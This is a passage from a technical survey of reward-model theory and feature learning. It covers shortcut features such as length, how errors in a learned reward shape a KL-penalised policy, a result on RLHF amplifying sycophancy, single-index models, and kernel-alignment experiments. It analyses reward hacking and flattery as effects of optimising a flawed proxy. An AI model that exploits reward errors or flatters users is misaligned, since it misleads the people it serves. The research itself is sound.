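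*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) attributes a related failure, overfitting in reward learning, to using the logistic loss on data in which some responses appear in very few comparisons. If a response appears once and wins, its observed win rate is 100%, so training keeps raising its score. In an example with three possible responses, the policy trained on the resulting scores chooses one with a true reward of zero.

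However, stopping early leaves the model nearer to the average difference. Near zero, the logistic loss has a curvature of ¼, so the model fits a direction with eigenvalue λ in roughly 4/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate. In the quality-and-length example with η = 0.01, that is about 95 steps for the mostly-length direction and 500 for the mostly-quality one, so a run of 200 steps is long enough to fit the first but not the second. A single pass through the data may therefore avoid fitting the raters' mistakes but leave a length weight that further training on the same data would have removed.

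The prediction that training first moves along Σβ applies to plain gradient descent. *ABC-Align* uses Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so in the example it goes along (1, 1) instead of (1, 0.8), and the cosine with β falls from 0.78 to 0.71.

### Testable predictions

The linear theory predicts that a reward model will learn features that predict the recorded choices, whether or not people value those features. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* treats this as a problem of causal misidentification and argues for targeted interventions when collecting data. Passively observed comparisons may not separate a feature that caused a choice from one that accompanied it. If real reward models behave like the linear model, we should observe the following.

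1. **Concentration.** Training all the weights should make the hidden layers concentrate on the direction that determines the score. Probes for other properties of the response, or for the topic of the prompt, should need more labels or do worse than on the original language model. The effect should be weak if the weights change little from their pretrained values.

2. **Order of learning.** After a few steps of gradient descent, the change in scores should follow the average difference between preferred and rejected features, computed before training. Features that vary a lot within prompts should come first, even if people care more about others. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) reports a similar pattern for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The more distinguishable the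 preferred and rejected samples for a behaviour, the faster the model learned it, so the order need not match human priorities.

3. **Persistence of shortcuts.** The weight on length should fall during training if the features also reveal quality. If they reveal it only partly, some weight should remain however many similar pairs developers add. It should fall when they add pairs that break the correlation between length and quality. A length weight that survived even with clear quality features, balanced pairs and long training would count against the theory.

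4. **Same-source accuracy.** Using a shortcut should raise accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source while lowering it where the correlation reverses, as in the example with noisy quality. Kernel alignment should not predict accuracy once the models have converged, because linear networks of different depths have different alignment but rank responses in the same way.

5. **Transfer.** Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average preferred-minus-rejected differences in two datasets. A first gradient step on the first dataset changes the average score difference on the second by (η/2) μ₁ · μ₂ in a one-layer model. Early transfer should therefore help when this product is positive and hurt when it is negative. In the quality-and-length example, reversing the covariance gives 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so transfer still helps a little. With covariances of 1.2 and −1.2 the product would be −0.44, and training on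 one source would at first lower the average score difference on the other, even though people in both value only quality.

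## Theories of a learned reward that is then optimised

Several papers from 2026 analyse how errors in a learned reward affect a policy that developers optimise against it.

### Why accuracy on reference data is not enough

In RLHF, developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty of T × KL(π‖π_ref). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref, which is the language model before this training. The exact optimum is the tilted policy:

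π_T(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / T )

The temperature T controls how strongly the policy concentrates on high scores. (Several of the papers write β for the temperature or its inverse, but here β is still the target direction.) *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that the tilted policy is the unique optimum, and that any other policy's objective value is lower by exactly T times its KL divergence from the tilted policy.

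Suppose 999 in 1,000 reference responses are ordinary, with a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining one is defective, with a true reward of −1, but gets a score of 9. On reference data, the mean squared error is only 0.1, and 0.2% of random pairs include a defective response. The tilted policy produces defective responses 0.6% of the time at T = 5, 8% at T = 2 and 89% at T = 1. A reward model that instead scored every response 0.32 too high would have the same mean squared error, but would produce the same policy as the true reward.

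Average scores can mislead in a similar way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that tilting makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour correlates positively with exp(r/T) among reference responses. Suppose half of these responses flatter the user. One in ten flattering responses scores 5 and the rest score 0, while every other response scores 1. The flattering responses have the lower average score, and tilting at T = 5 reduces their share slightly, to 49%. Tilting at T = 1 raises it to 85%, because the few responses that score 5 then receive most of the weight.

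More comparisons help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) computed tilted policies on pools of 8,192 responses per prompt and judged them with a separate "gold" reward. The gain in gold reward grew like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this square root, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only 41%.

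### Bounds that leave out feature learning

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) assume a linear reward v* · φ(x, y) with fixed features φ. The policy is the tilted policy for some weight vector v, and training adjusts v to maximise the penalised reward on n prompts. At T = 1 the gradient is V(v* − v), where V is the covariance of the features among responses to the same prompt, averaged over the training prompts. Training therefore recovers v* in every direction in which the features of those responses differ, but gives no information about v* in other directions.

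Their main assumption, feature coverage, is that these directions account for every feature vector, including those from new prompts, up to a remainder that shrinks like 1/n. (A feature that depends only on the prompt breaks this assumption as written, but subtracting it would fix the problem without changing the policy.) Under feature coverage, replacing one training prompt hardly changes the objective on any prompt, a property called algorithmic stability. Li and colleagues deduce that the policy's shortfall is of order 1/√n, up to logarithms. This rate does not include the number of features, but its constants depend on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of V. Gradient ascent achieves the same rate after about n² steps and stochastic gradient ascent after about n⁴, or a million and a trillion steps respectively for 1,000 prompts.

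In this theory, the true reward is available throughout training, so the bound covers generalisation to new prompts but not errors in a learned reward.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, do allow for such errors. They compare the objective that developers estimate, using a learned reward and a finite sample, with the true one. Their bound on the difference has three parts:

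- **Sampling error** shrinks as 1/√n with the number of prompts. Sampling more responses per prompt removes only part of it.
- **Clipping error** arises because developers often cap the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) for each response to stabilise the KL estimate. More data does not remove this error. A lower cap increases it but reduces the sampling error. With 1,000 prompts, four responses each and 95% confidence, the bound is tightest when the cap affects about 14% of responses. With 10,000 prompts it is about 4%.
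- **Reward shift error** is at most C√L, where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. C² is the average, over that distribution, of the squared ratio between the policy's probabilities and the training probabilities.

The last part can be close to exact. Suppose a reward model overrates 0.1% of training responses by 1 and scores the rest correctly, so √L = 0.032. If the policy produces the overrated responses half the time, C = 15.8 and the bound is 0.5, which is also the actual error.

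C can rise very quickly as the temperature falls. If scores among reference responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a short calculation gives KL = 1/(2T²) and C = exp(KL):

| Temperature | KL from reference | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2,981 |

Tang and colleagues allow the reward to be nonlinear. They treat the reward model as a black box with error L, so their bound can't show how L depends on the features the model learned. Developers also can't measure L from comparisons, because adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would increase L without changing any preference probability or the tilted policy.

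### Single-index rewards and their exponents

The closest published theory of feature learning in a reward model is by Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*. An input x stands for a prompt and response together, and consists of D independent standard Gaussian numbers. The true reward depends on only one direction:

r*(x) = ψ(β · x)

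This is a Gaussian single-index model with link function ψ. Higuchi and colleagues assume that ψ is a polynomial with a finite maximum. Each label is the true reward plus bounded random noise.

How hard β is to find depends on the shape of ψ. Hermite polynomials make this precise. The first four are

He₁ = z,  He₂ = z² − 1,  He₃ = z³ − 3z,  He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3

For a Gaussian z, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero, so ψ splits into uncorrelated components of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. The information exponent is the lowest degree of at least 1 with a nonzero component.

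A neuron with a random weight vector of length 1 has an overlap of about 1/√D with β. The degree-k component pulls the neuron towards β with a strength proportional to the overlap to the power k − 1. With D = 10,000, the overlap is about 0.01, so the pull is of order 1 for degree 1, 0.01 for degree 2 and 0.000001 for degree 4. If training uses each example once, learning a link with information exponent k ≥ 3 requires about D^(k−1) examples.

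Transforming the labels can make the problem much easier. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. For example, ψ = −He₄, which has its maximum of 6 at z = ±√3, has an information exponent of 4. But the average of ψ(z)² He₂(z) is 192, so the squared labels have an information exponent of 2. No transformation can reach 1, because ψ is even and so is any function of it, so the generative exponent is 2.

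Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) show in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that the same pattern holds for every polynomial, with a generative exponent of 2 if the polynomial is symmetric in this way and 1 if it isn't. Links that aren't polynomials can be harder to learn. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives the example z² exp(−z²), whose generative exponent is 4. Damian and colleagues' lower bound implies that a broad class of efficient algorithms needs at least about D² examples to learn such a link.

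### Recovering the hidden direction

Higuchi and colleagues train a network with one hidden layer in two stages. In the first, the output weights keep their random initial values and only the hidden weight vectors change, each staying at length 1. The loss on each example is

exp(y / T₁) × (y − prediction)²

where T₁ is the feature-learning temperature. While the predictions are small, the gradient depends on the labels mainly through

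y exp(y / T₁) = y + y²/T₁ + y³/(2T₁²) + ⋯

The weighting thus provides the transformation that the generative exponent requires. For ψ = −He₄, the first term contributes no degree-2 signal, but the second contributes 192/T₁.

They prove that once T₁ is large enough, a constant fraction of the neurons recover β to any desired accuracy. The others may fail because their random output weight has the wrong sign or their initial overlap is too small. When the generative exponent is 2, the number of steps needed to gain a substantial overlap grows like D, up to logarithmic factors. For −He₄ with D = 10,000, this lowers the figure from order 10¹² to order 10⁴, ignoring constants.

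The threshold does not depend on D. Earlier proofs needed a temperature that grew with powers of log D, which would make the weights nearly equal and weaken the signal. A threshold independent of D can still be large. In the example, the next term of the signal is −13,824/T₁², which is equal in size to the leading term at T₁ = 72, although the reward never exceeds 6. The signal can remain nonzero well below that temperature. At T₁ = 10 without noise, numerical integration gives a signal of about 3.3, compared with the 19.2 that the leading term predicts.

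Higuchi and colleagues interpret the threshold as a warning against lowering the temperature too early, when a few misleading high-reward examples could dominate training. This is plausible, but the theorem gives a sufficient condition and does not show that training fails below the threshold.

Many rewards would not need the weighting. If a reward tends to increase along β, its link has a degree-1 component, and ordinary training finds the direction with about D examples. Reusing data is another way to transform the labels. Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network on the link He₃. The network reached a low error with roughly D examples when it took repeated steps on them, while a single pass still failed with on the order of D² examples. This could matter for reward models, which usually train for one epoch, but only if their rewards lack low-degree components.

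### The value gap and the deployment temperature

The second stage keeps the hidden weights fixed and fits the output weights by weighted ridge regression on fresh examples. The resulting reward defines a tilted policy at a deployment temperature T₂, which can be lower than T₁. Higuchi and colleagues compare this policy's average true reward with that of a target policy, the true reward's tilted policy at temperature T*. They split the difference, or value gap, into three terms.

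The temperature term is the effect of using T₂ instead of T* with the true reward. At low temperatures, the average true reward is roughly its maximum minus T/(2p), where p = 1 for a rounded peak and is larger for a flatter one. With ψ = −He₄, using T₂ = 0.5 instead of T* = 0.1 therefore lowers the average true reward by about 0.2.

The truncation term comes from excluding inputs beyond a fixed radius in the directions the network uses. Without this restriction, a fitted polynomial could grow so fast far from the data that the tilted policy would not exist. The proof therefore rules out the most extreme form of reward hacking by assumption.

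The learning term is the loss from using the fitted reward r̂ instead of r*. To bound it, Higuchi and colleagues move gradually from r* to r̂. At each point along the way, the average true reward changes at the rate

(1/T₂) × Cov( r*, r̂ − r* )

with the covariance taken under the tilted policy at that point. A constant error cancels, and an error does harm when it is negatively correlated with the true reward among the responses the policy currently favours. Lowering T₂ amplifies errors through the factor 1/T₂. It also concentrates the policy on fewer responses, so the error on those responses matters more and fewer examples help to reduce it.

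The regression gives high-reward examples more weight to improve accuracy where the policy will go. The ideal version weights each example by exp(y/T₂), where y is its label. These weights favour examples whose noise happened to be positive, so the fitted reward is too high. Because the noise has the same distribution everywhere, the excess is a constant and cancels.

Real raters may be noisier about some responses than others, and then the inflation in the fitted reward would not cancel. At T₂ = 0.5, noise between −1 and 1 inflates the reward by 0.54, while noise between −0.2 and 0.2 inflates it by only 0.03. The policy would produce responses with the noisier labels 2.8 times as often as equally good responses with the less noisy labels.

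The more practical version takes its weights from an imperfect proxy reward. The proxy may concentrate the weight on a small region where its own scores are high, leaving few effective examples for the responses that are truly best. The error bounds then grow faster as the temperature falls. The table shows the effect of halving T₂ when the true reward has a rounded peak and the network's hidden weights and β together span 10 dimensions, assuming that the weighted examples cover the policy's responses equally well at both temperatures.

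| Source of the weights | Approximation error grows by | Sampling error grows by | Extra data to offset the sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 3.4× | 2.6× | 45× |
| Proxy with a rounded peak | 11× | 4.8× | 512× |
| Proxy, worst case | 64× | 11× | 16,384× |

These are upper bounds, so the actual harm from a proxy may be smaller. The proxy in the theorem is also crude, because it combines recovered hidden weights with the network's initial random output weights. The number of dimensions can increase with the number of neurons, so a wider network may have a worse bound at low temperatures even though it can approximate the reward better.

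Higuchi and colleagues suggest finding the temperatures at which the bound on the learning term is acceptable, then choosing the one that loses the least to temperature and truncation. Developers who repeatedly retrain a policy may deploy it at a lower temperature than they intend. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that if each round reaches its optimum and the result becomes the next reference policy, K rounds at temperature T are equivalent to one round at T/K. For example, eight rounds at temperature 0.8 are equivalent to one round at 0.1.

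### How far the single-index theory applies

The labels in this theory are noisy rewards, not comparisons. A comparison has only two outcomes, so any transformation of its label is a linear function of the label, and weighting by the label can't lower the information exponent. Raters' choices may lower it instead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a response beats a random reference response is a nonlinear function of its reward. When the reward is a small multiple of −He₄, this function has a degree-2 component. β may therefore be about as easy to learn from comparisons as from scalar labels, but Higuchi and colleagues' theorem does not cover comparisons.

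Preference labels are also very noisy. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that with strong noise, efficient algorithms can need far more data than the statistical minimum even when the generative exponent is 2.

Because the inputs are Gaussian, every direction orthogonal to β is independent of the reward, so no shortcut feature can stand in for quality as length did in the earlier example. Errors come only from limited data, limited width and imperfect recovery of β, and the model does not cover biases that persist with unlimited data.

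Good responses are also common in the reference data. With ψ = −He₄, about 8% of reference responses have a reward within 0.5 of the maximum, whatever the dimension. Developers often optimise a policy because the best responses are rare, and the policy then has to move much further from the reference data.

In the theoretical setup, the reward has only one relevant direction, the layers train one after another, and the policy reaches its exact optimum. Real reward models probably need several directions, and their layers usually train together.

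### Feature recovery and kernel alignment

In a linear network, the first layer initially turns towards the average of yx. For a single-index reward with Gaussian inputs, that average is β times the degree-1 coefficient of ψ, so the linear theory describes feature recovery only when the information exponent is 1. For −He₄ the average is zero, so a linear network would align with sampling noise. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for linear attention, a simplified transformer layer. Linear attention extracts only the degree-1 component, and the rest of the link acts as extra noise. Nonlinear neurons can respond to higher-degree components because the gradient for each neuron depends on its current direction.

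Higuchi and colleagues measure each neuron's overlap with β rather than the kernel's alignment with the labels. A hidden layer that computes exactly β · x has recovered the direction, and its kernel is (β · x)(β · x′). For −He₄, however, the labels are uncorrelated with β · x, so with unlimited data the kernel alignment is zero. The kernel can align with the labels only once the layer also computes nonlinear functions of β · x, which the random biases in the second stage help it do. Low alignment in a nonlinear reward model is therefore weak evidence that the model has missed the relevant features.

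In both accounts, the representation changes before the network fits the target. In silent alignment, this order follows from small initial weights, and the final function is the kernel regression solution with the learned kernel. Higuchi and colleagues impose the order by freezing the hidden layer before they fit the output weights by ridge regression, which is also a fixed-kernel method.

The theories differ on whether learning the features improves predictions. In a linear network with one output, it doesn't. For a single-index polynomial of degree q in D input dimensions, Lee and colleagues report that kernel methods whose kernel treats all directions alike, including networks in the lazy regime, need about D^q examples, while a network that learns the direction needs only about D, up to logarithmic factors. With q = 4 and D = 1,000, that is 10¹² examples compared with 10³, ignoring constants.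 *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) finds a related advantage for models that learn from examples in their input: its feature learner can use all the Hermite components of the target at once when the number of examples is proportional to D.

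## Experiments on alignment and generalisation in networks trained from scratch

The theories conflict on whether learned features improve predictions, so the question needs experiments. Most of these use the small image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes). The experiments provide good evidence that alignment happens in nonlinear networks and that it speeds up their training, but mixed evidence on whether it makes them more accurate on new inputs.

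### Whether alignment happens

In the odd-or-even digit experiment described earlier, Shan and Bordelon tracked the alignment A between the tangent kernel and the labels. The average over five random initialisations rose substantially and then levelled off. They repeated the experiment with ReLU networks of different depths. All started with similar alignment, and the deeper ones ended with more, as the linear theory predicts. As in linear networks, higher alignment alone is not evidence that the deeper networks learned better features.

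Atanasov and colleagues tested silent alignment by training a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of 0s and 1s. Alignment was complete by about time 50, while the loss and the size of the kernel only began to change at around time 300. Alignment also came before these changes in a network trained on 1,000 whitened CIFAR-10 images, and in a Wide ResNet (a convolutional network with wide layers and connections that skip over some of them) trained on 100.

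Real images are far from whitened. To test the effect of this, Atanasov and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes and raised each eigenvalue of their covariance matrix to a power q. Setting q = 1 leaves the images unchanged, and lowering q towards 0 whitens them. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, q = 0.5 reduces the ratio to 10. On nearly whitened images, A quickly reached a stable value. On more anisotropic images, A kept changing while the loss fell, much as it does in a linear network whose kernel turns from Σβ to β.

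They also compared each trained network with kernel regression. Regression with the final kernel reproduced the network's outputs closely on nearly whitened images and less closely on anisotropic ones, but it always did much better than regression with the initial kernel. So the change in the kernel altered the learned function, which can't happen in a linear network with one output. The comparison measures how well each kernel reproduces the network's outputs, not the labels, so it doesn't show that the change made the network more accurate. Test accuracy at different values of q is also hard to interpret, because fully whitening 1,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each makes them orthogonal, so images of the same class are no more alike than images of different classes.

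The rise in alignment does not seem to depend on the details of these set-ups. In *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Canatar and Pehlevan (2022) trained a network with four hidden layers on 10,000 MNIST images and found that its tangent kernel became steadily more aligned with the labels. *An Adaptive Tangent Feature Perspective of Neural Networks* (LeJeune and Alemohammad, 2023) gives a more general theoretical reason to expect a few directions to dominate. It shows that when training can transform the tangent features as well as fit weights to them, it favours approximately low-rank transformations.

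### Whether alignment speeds up training

Suppose a network's outputs f start near zero and it trains on the squared loss. The overlap between outputs and labels, yᵀf, then grows at the rate

η yᵀKy = η A ‖K‖_F ‖y‖²

For a kernel of a given size, the speed of early learning is therefore proportional to A. *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) derives a similar relation for classifiers.

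Shan and Bordelon's earlier comparison is a causal test. The network learned faster than a frozen kernel scaled up to the same final size. The data, loss and starting kernel were the same, so the change in the kernel's structure must explain the difference in speed. Alignment with the labels is only one part of that structure, although it's the part that the formula above isolates.

Shan and Bordelon varied the amount of alignment directly in a Wide ResNet trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images by dividing the output by γ and multiplying the learning rate by γ². At γ = 1, the network was wide enough that its kernel hardly changed. At larger γ, the loss curves started out similar and fell faster only once the kernel had begun to align, as one would expect if alignment caused the speedup. They then estimated their toy model's feature-learning rate from the initial and final alignment of one of these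 runs, and the model roughly reproduced the network's loss and alignment curves.

The speedup depends on how the learning rate is set. Yeom and colleagues multiply the output by a factor c and the learning rate by 1/c. In Shan and Bordelon's notation, c is 1/γ, so the learning rate rises only in proportion to γ, and the outputs change more slowly at first as γ increases. Yeom and colleagues therefore say that stronger feature learning generally needs more steps.

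### Alignment and accuracy across 36 networks

Gradient descent fits the directions with the largest kernel eigenvalues first, so if the kernel aligns with the target, training should favour functions that resemble the target. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) proposed that alignment therefore acts as a regulariser by favouring some functions over others.

Canatar and Pehlevan looked for a link between alignment and accuracy in trained networks. They trained an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in 48 configurations, varying the skip connections, batch size, learning rate, momentum and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). They kept the 36 networks that reached a training accuracy above 95%. For ten layers of each network, they computed a kernel from the inner products of the hidden activations, centred it to remove its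 constant part, and measured its alignment with the labels. Alignment increased from layer to layer on both training and test images.

| Alignment measure | Correlation with test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last layer, training images | 0.53 |
| Last layer, test images | 0.85 |
| Average over layers, training images | 0.83 |
| Average over layers, test images | 0.92 |

The correlations for test images are less impressive than they look, because computing them requires the test labels and they therefore partly measure test performance itself. On training images, one network had an alignment of nearly 1 in its last two layers, but its test accuracy was only 75.2%, compared with 94.7% for the best network.

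This design can't show whether alignment affects test accuracy, because networks with different alignment also had different training settings. Momentum had a correlation of 0.94 with last-layer alignment on training images but only 0.45 with test accuracy. For augmentation, the figures were 0.16 and 0.81. Both settings are balanced across the 36 networks, so their effects can be removed from the published correlations. This leaves a correlation of about −0.2 between last-layer training alignment and test accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few networks. Alignment averaged over layers may predict test accuracy better, but the published figures don't allow the same calculation.

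### Strength and quality of feature learning

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, argue that researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. They distinguish the strength of feature learning, meaning how far the representation moves from its starting point, from the quality of the features, meaning how much the move improves predictions. Their main measure of strength is one minus the centred alignment between the initial and current tangent kernels. They measure quality by a gap in test error:

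gap = error of regression with the network's initial kernel − error of the trained network

They use "decoupled" to mean that a network can have either one without the other. If the initial kernel already suits the task, a network can generalise well while its features barely change.

One test of whether alignment strength tracks generalisation compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. A network can't learn to predict shuffled labels on new inputs, so alignment strength would have to differ between the two if it tracked generalisation. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, alignment strength was about the same in both cases.

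Göring and colleagues also used staircase functions, which are sums of products in which each term can build on the one before, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Networks trained on more than about 1,000 examples of these functions beat their initial kernels by orders of magnitude. At the original output scale, strength seemed informative, because from about 3,000 examples it rose for true labels but not for shuffled ones. When they multiplied the network's output by 100, this difference disappeared, while the test error hardly changed.

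A measure based on the last hidden layer did no better. The number of the layer's leading eigenfunctions needed to account for 95% of the network's output was similar for true and shuffled labels. It's hard to draw conclusions from another measure, of how many dimensions a network devotes to each feature, because the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about which labels gave the sparser pattern.

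Shuffling the labels shows that a large change in the kernel isn't enough for good generalisation. Alignment with the training labels isn't enough either, since Shan and Bordelon's two-layer network aligned its kernel with random labels. Feature learning still helped the rescaled network, which did far better on staircase functions than its initial kernel did. This would have been impossible with a fixed kernel, so the kernel must have changed in some useful way that a single similarity score doesn't capture.

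On CIFAR-10, the network and its initial kernel had similar test errors up to about 10,000 examples. The 2021 experiments used 100 or 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Although the architectures differ, this suggests that feature learning could do little to improve accuracy in those experiments.

"Alignment" can also mean similarity between the representations of separately trained networks, and this too is an unreliable guide to accuracy. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, solve the case of two-layer linear networks trained on independent noisy samples. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, their formula gives a correlation between the directions that two networks learn of 0.08 with 0.1 examples per input dimension, and 0.29 with 1.1. Between these two cases, the test error given by the standard formula rises from 0.93 to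 2.5 times the target's variance, because a linear model overfits noise most when it has about as many examples as dimensions.

### How much feature learning is best

Yeom and colleagues tested whether test accuracy keeps rising as feature learning gets stronger by varying the output multiplier c, where a smaller c means stronger feature learning. They trained four standard image networks on CIFAR-100, at many learning rates and with three random seeds each, and compared only settings in which every run passed 99% training accuracy.

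All four networks did best at an intermediate strength. One reached its best test accuracy, 59.76%, at c = 1/16, compared with 53.57% at the default c = 1, even with the learning rate tuned separately for each value. Reducing c further lowered accuracy. In another experiment, on artificially generated photographs of dogs, the benefit of choosing the right strength grew with the number of independent ways the images could vary.

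They explain the decline by over-alignment, described earlier, in which neurons align too closely with the average of the training sample. In their theory, training confines the predictor to a cone around this average, and stronger feature learning narrows the cone. The avoidable test error then has two parts. The over-alignment part is the avoidable error of the best predictor inside the cone, and the over-fitting part is the additional error of the predictor that training finds. As the cone narrows, over-fitting shrinks, but the cone may no longer contain the true direction.

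The theory predicts that the best c should shrink at least as fast as 1/(n²h), where n is the number of training examples and h is the width. At that rate, doubling the data divides the best c by four, and doubling the width halves it. In five-layer convolutional networks trained on images, the best values of c followed this scaling closely.

Because the experimenters set c themselves and every network fitted its training data, this is much better evidence that output scale affects test accuracy than a correlation across networks would be. But output scale changes how long training takes and which solution it reaches, as well as how far the kernel aligns, so we can't attribute the six-point gain to alignment alone.

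### Why weight matrices match average gradients

Another line of work measures feature learning in the weights instead of the tangent kernel. For a layer with weight matrix W, the Gram matrix WᵀW records which directions of the layer's input h it amplifies. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) records which of those directions affect the network's output:

AGOP = average of (∇_h f)(∇_h f)ᵀ over the training inputs

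The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that, after training, each layer's WᵀW is proportional to some power of the average gradient outer product (AGOP). If this holds, each layer amplifies the directions that most affect the output.

In a deep linear network with one output, the ansatz follows from the rank-one form of the weights. The gradient with respect to the input is sβ everywhere, so the AGOP is s²ββᵀ. The first layer has W₁ᵀW₁ = u²ββᵀ with u^L = s, which is the AGOP raised to the power 1/L. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the power is 1/L throughout training if the layers start balanced. If they don't, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) eventually produces the same relation. They also give examples of nonlinear networks that fit their training data arbitrarily closely but violate the ansatz.

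For nonlinear networks, *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) explains the match with the chain rule. Let p be the gradient of the output with respect to Wh. Then ∇_h f = Wᵀp, so

AGOP = WᵀPW, where P is the average of ppᵀ

If P were the identity, the AGOP would equal WᵀW. Otherwise, the two match only if the output side of W aligns with the main directions of P. Gradient descent tends to produce this alignment because each step adds a multiple of phᵀ to W, and P is built from the same vectors p. *Gradient descent induces alignment between weights and the pre-activation tangents* finds that the match emerges early in training, at a speed predictable from simple statistics of the inputs and labels.

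Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive an exact relation to replace the ansatz. With weight decay of strength λ, training can stop only where the gradient of the loss cancels the pull of the penalty. Multiplying that condition by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (∇_h ℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. In five-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this generally matched the trained weights better than the AGOP did. It describes only the end point, though, and fits poorly for most of training.

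The paper also constructs a case where the ansatz fails badly. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 inputs are the point (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point only x₁ and x₂ affect the output, so they dominate the AGOP. But most of the weight is on x₃ and x₄, because the network needs large weights to fit the rare inputs. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the exact relation. Average gradients can therefore miss a feature that takes up most of a layer if it matters only on rare inputs.

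### The feature learning equation and target linearity

Cha, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Gram Matrix Captures Sequential Feature Linearization in Deep Networks*, follow the Gram matrix during training. They start from an identity that they call the feature learning equation:

(∇_h ℓ) hᵀ = Wᵀ ∇_W ℓ

The left side of the identity describes how the layer's input would have to change to reduce the loss, and the right side involves the gradient of the weights. A small gradient step therefore changes WᵀW in the same way as it would change hhᵀ if one could train h directly. In the experiments, the predicted change had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual change in WᵀW, compared with 0.71 for the AGOP. *The Reference Matters* (2026) uses the same identity to study fine-tuned models by comparing their Gram matrices with those of the pretrained model.

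To test whether the Gram matrix matters for performance, Cha and colleagues removed the part of each gradient step that leaves the matrix unchanged. Three-layer networks trained this way matched or beat ordinary gradient descent on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and fell slightly behind on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they matched ordinary training's best accuracy within four or five epochs. These results show that changes to the Gram matrix are enough for normal performance. Showing that they are necessary would require training with only the removed part.

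Cha and colleagues also propose a measure called target linearity, the share of the target's variance (R²) that a linear regression on a layer's activations can explain. If the target is a linear function of the inputs, target linearity is already 1 in the raw inputs, whereas kernel alignment can be close to zero. For their theory, they replace target linearity with a simpler quantity, the numerator of the alignment A, which is yᵀGy, where G holds the inner products of the layer's outputs. They don't divide it by the size of G, so it also rises when the activations only get larger.

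In four-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, target linearity increased during training and from layer to layer. Both networks passed 90% training accuracy, but test accuracy was about 50% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100. Target linearity in the last layer, measured on training images, was above 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and about 0.15 for CIFAR-100. The network with higher target linearity therefore also had higher test accuracy, even though both fitted their training data well. But this is a correlation across two datasets that also differ in the number of classes and the number of images per class.

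### Experiments that change only the kernel

Running the same regression with different kernels is the most direct way to test whether an aligned kernel predicts better. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) compares an ordinary ReLU kernel with one that has an added spike along the true direction of a single-index target in 300 dimensions. As the number of examples grew, the test error of a trained two-layer network approached that of regression with the spiked kernel. The design isolates the effect of the kernel, but the experimenters built the true direction into the spiked kernel, while the network had to learn it from the data. Part of the spiked kernel's advantage therefore comes from outside information, as in the earlier example of transfer to a second task.

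Recursive feature machines avoid this problem because they learn the kernel from the training data they fit. The algorithm applies a standard kernel to transformed inputs Wx, starting with W equal to the identity. It fits the training labels by kernel regression, computes the AGOP of the fitted function, sets W to a power of that matrix, and repeats. Boix-Adsera and colleagues ran it on 120 small tabular datasets. Average test accuracy was 83.71% with the fixed kernel and 85.10% with the learned one. Replacing the AGOP with their exact relation gave 85.22%.

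This is the clearest evidence here that adapting a kernel to the target can improve predictions, though the average gain is modest and the algorithm is not a neural network trained by gradient descent. It also shows why the linear result does not carry over. With a nonlinear kernel, shrinking an irrelevant input makes examples that differ only in that input more similar, so the regression can generalise from one to the other. On a synthetic task where the label depends on the product of two to four of the 50 inputs, the learned W concentrated on exactly those inputs.

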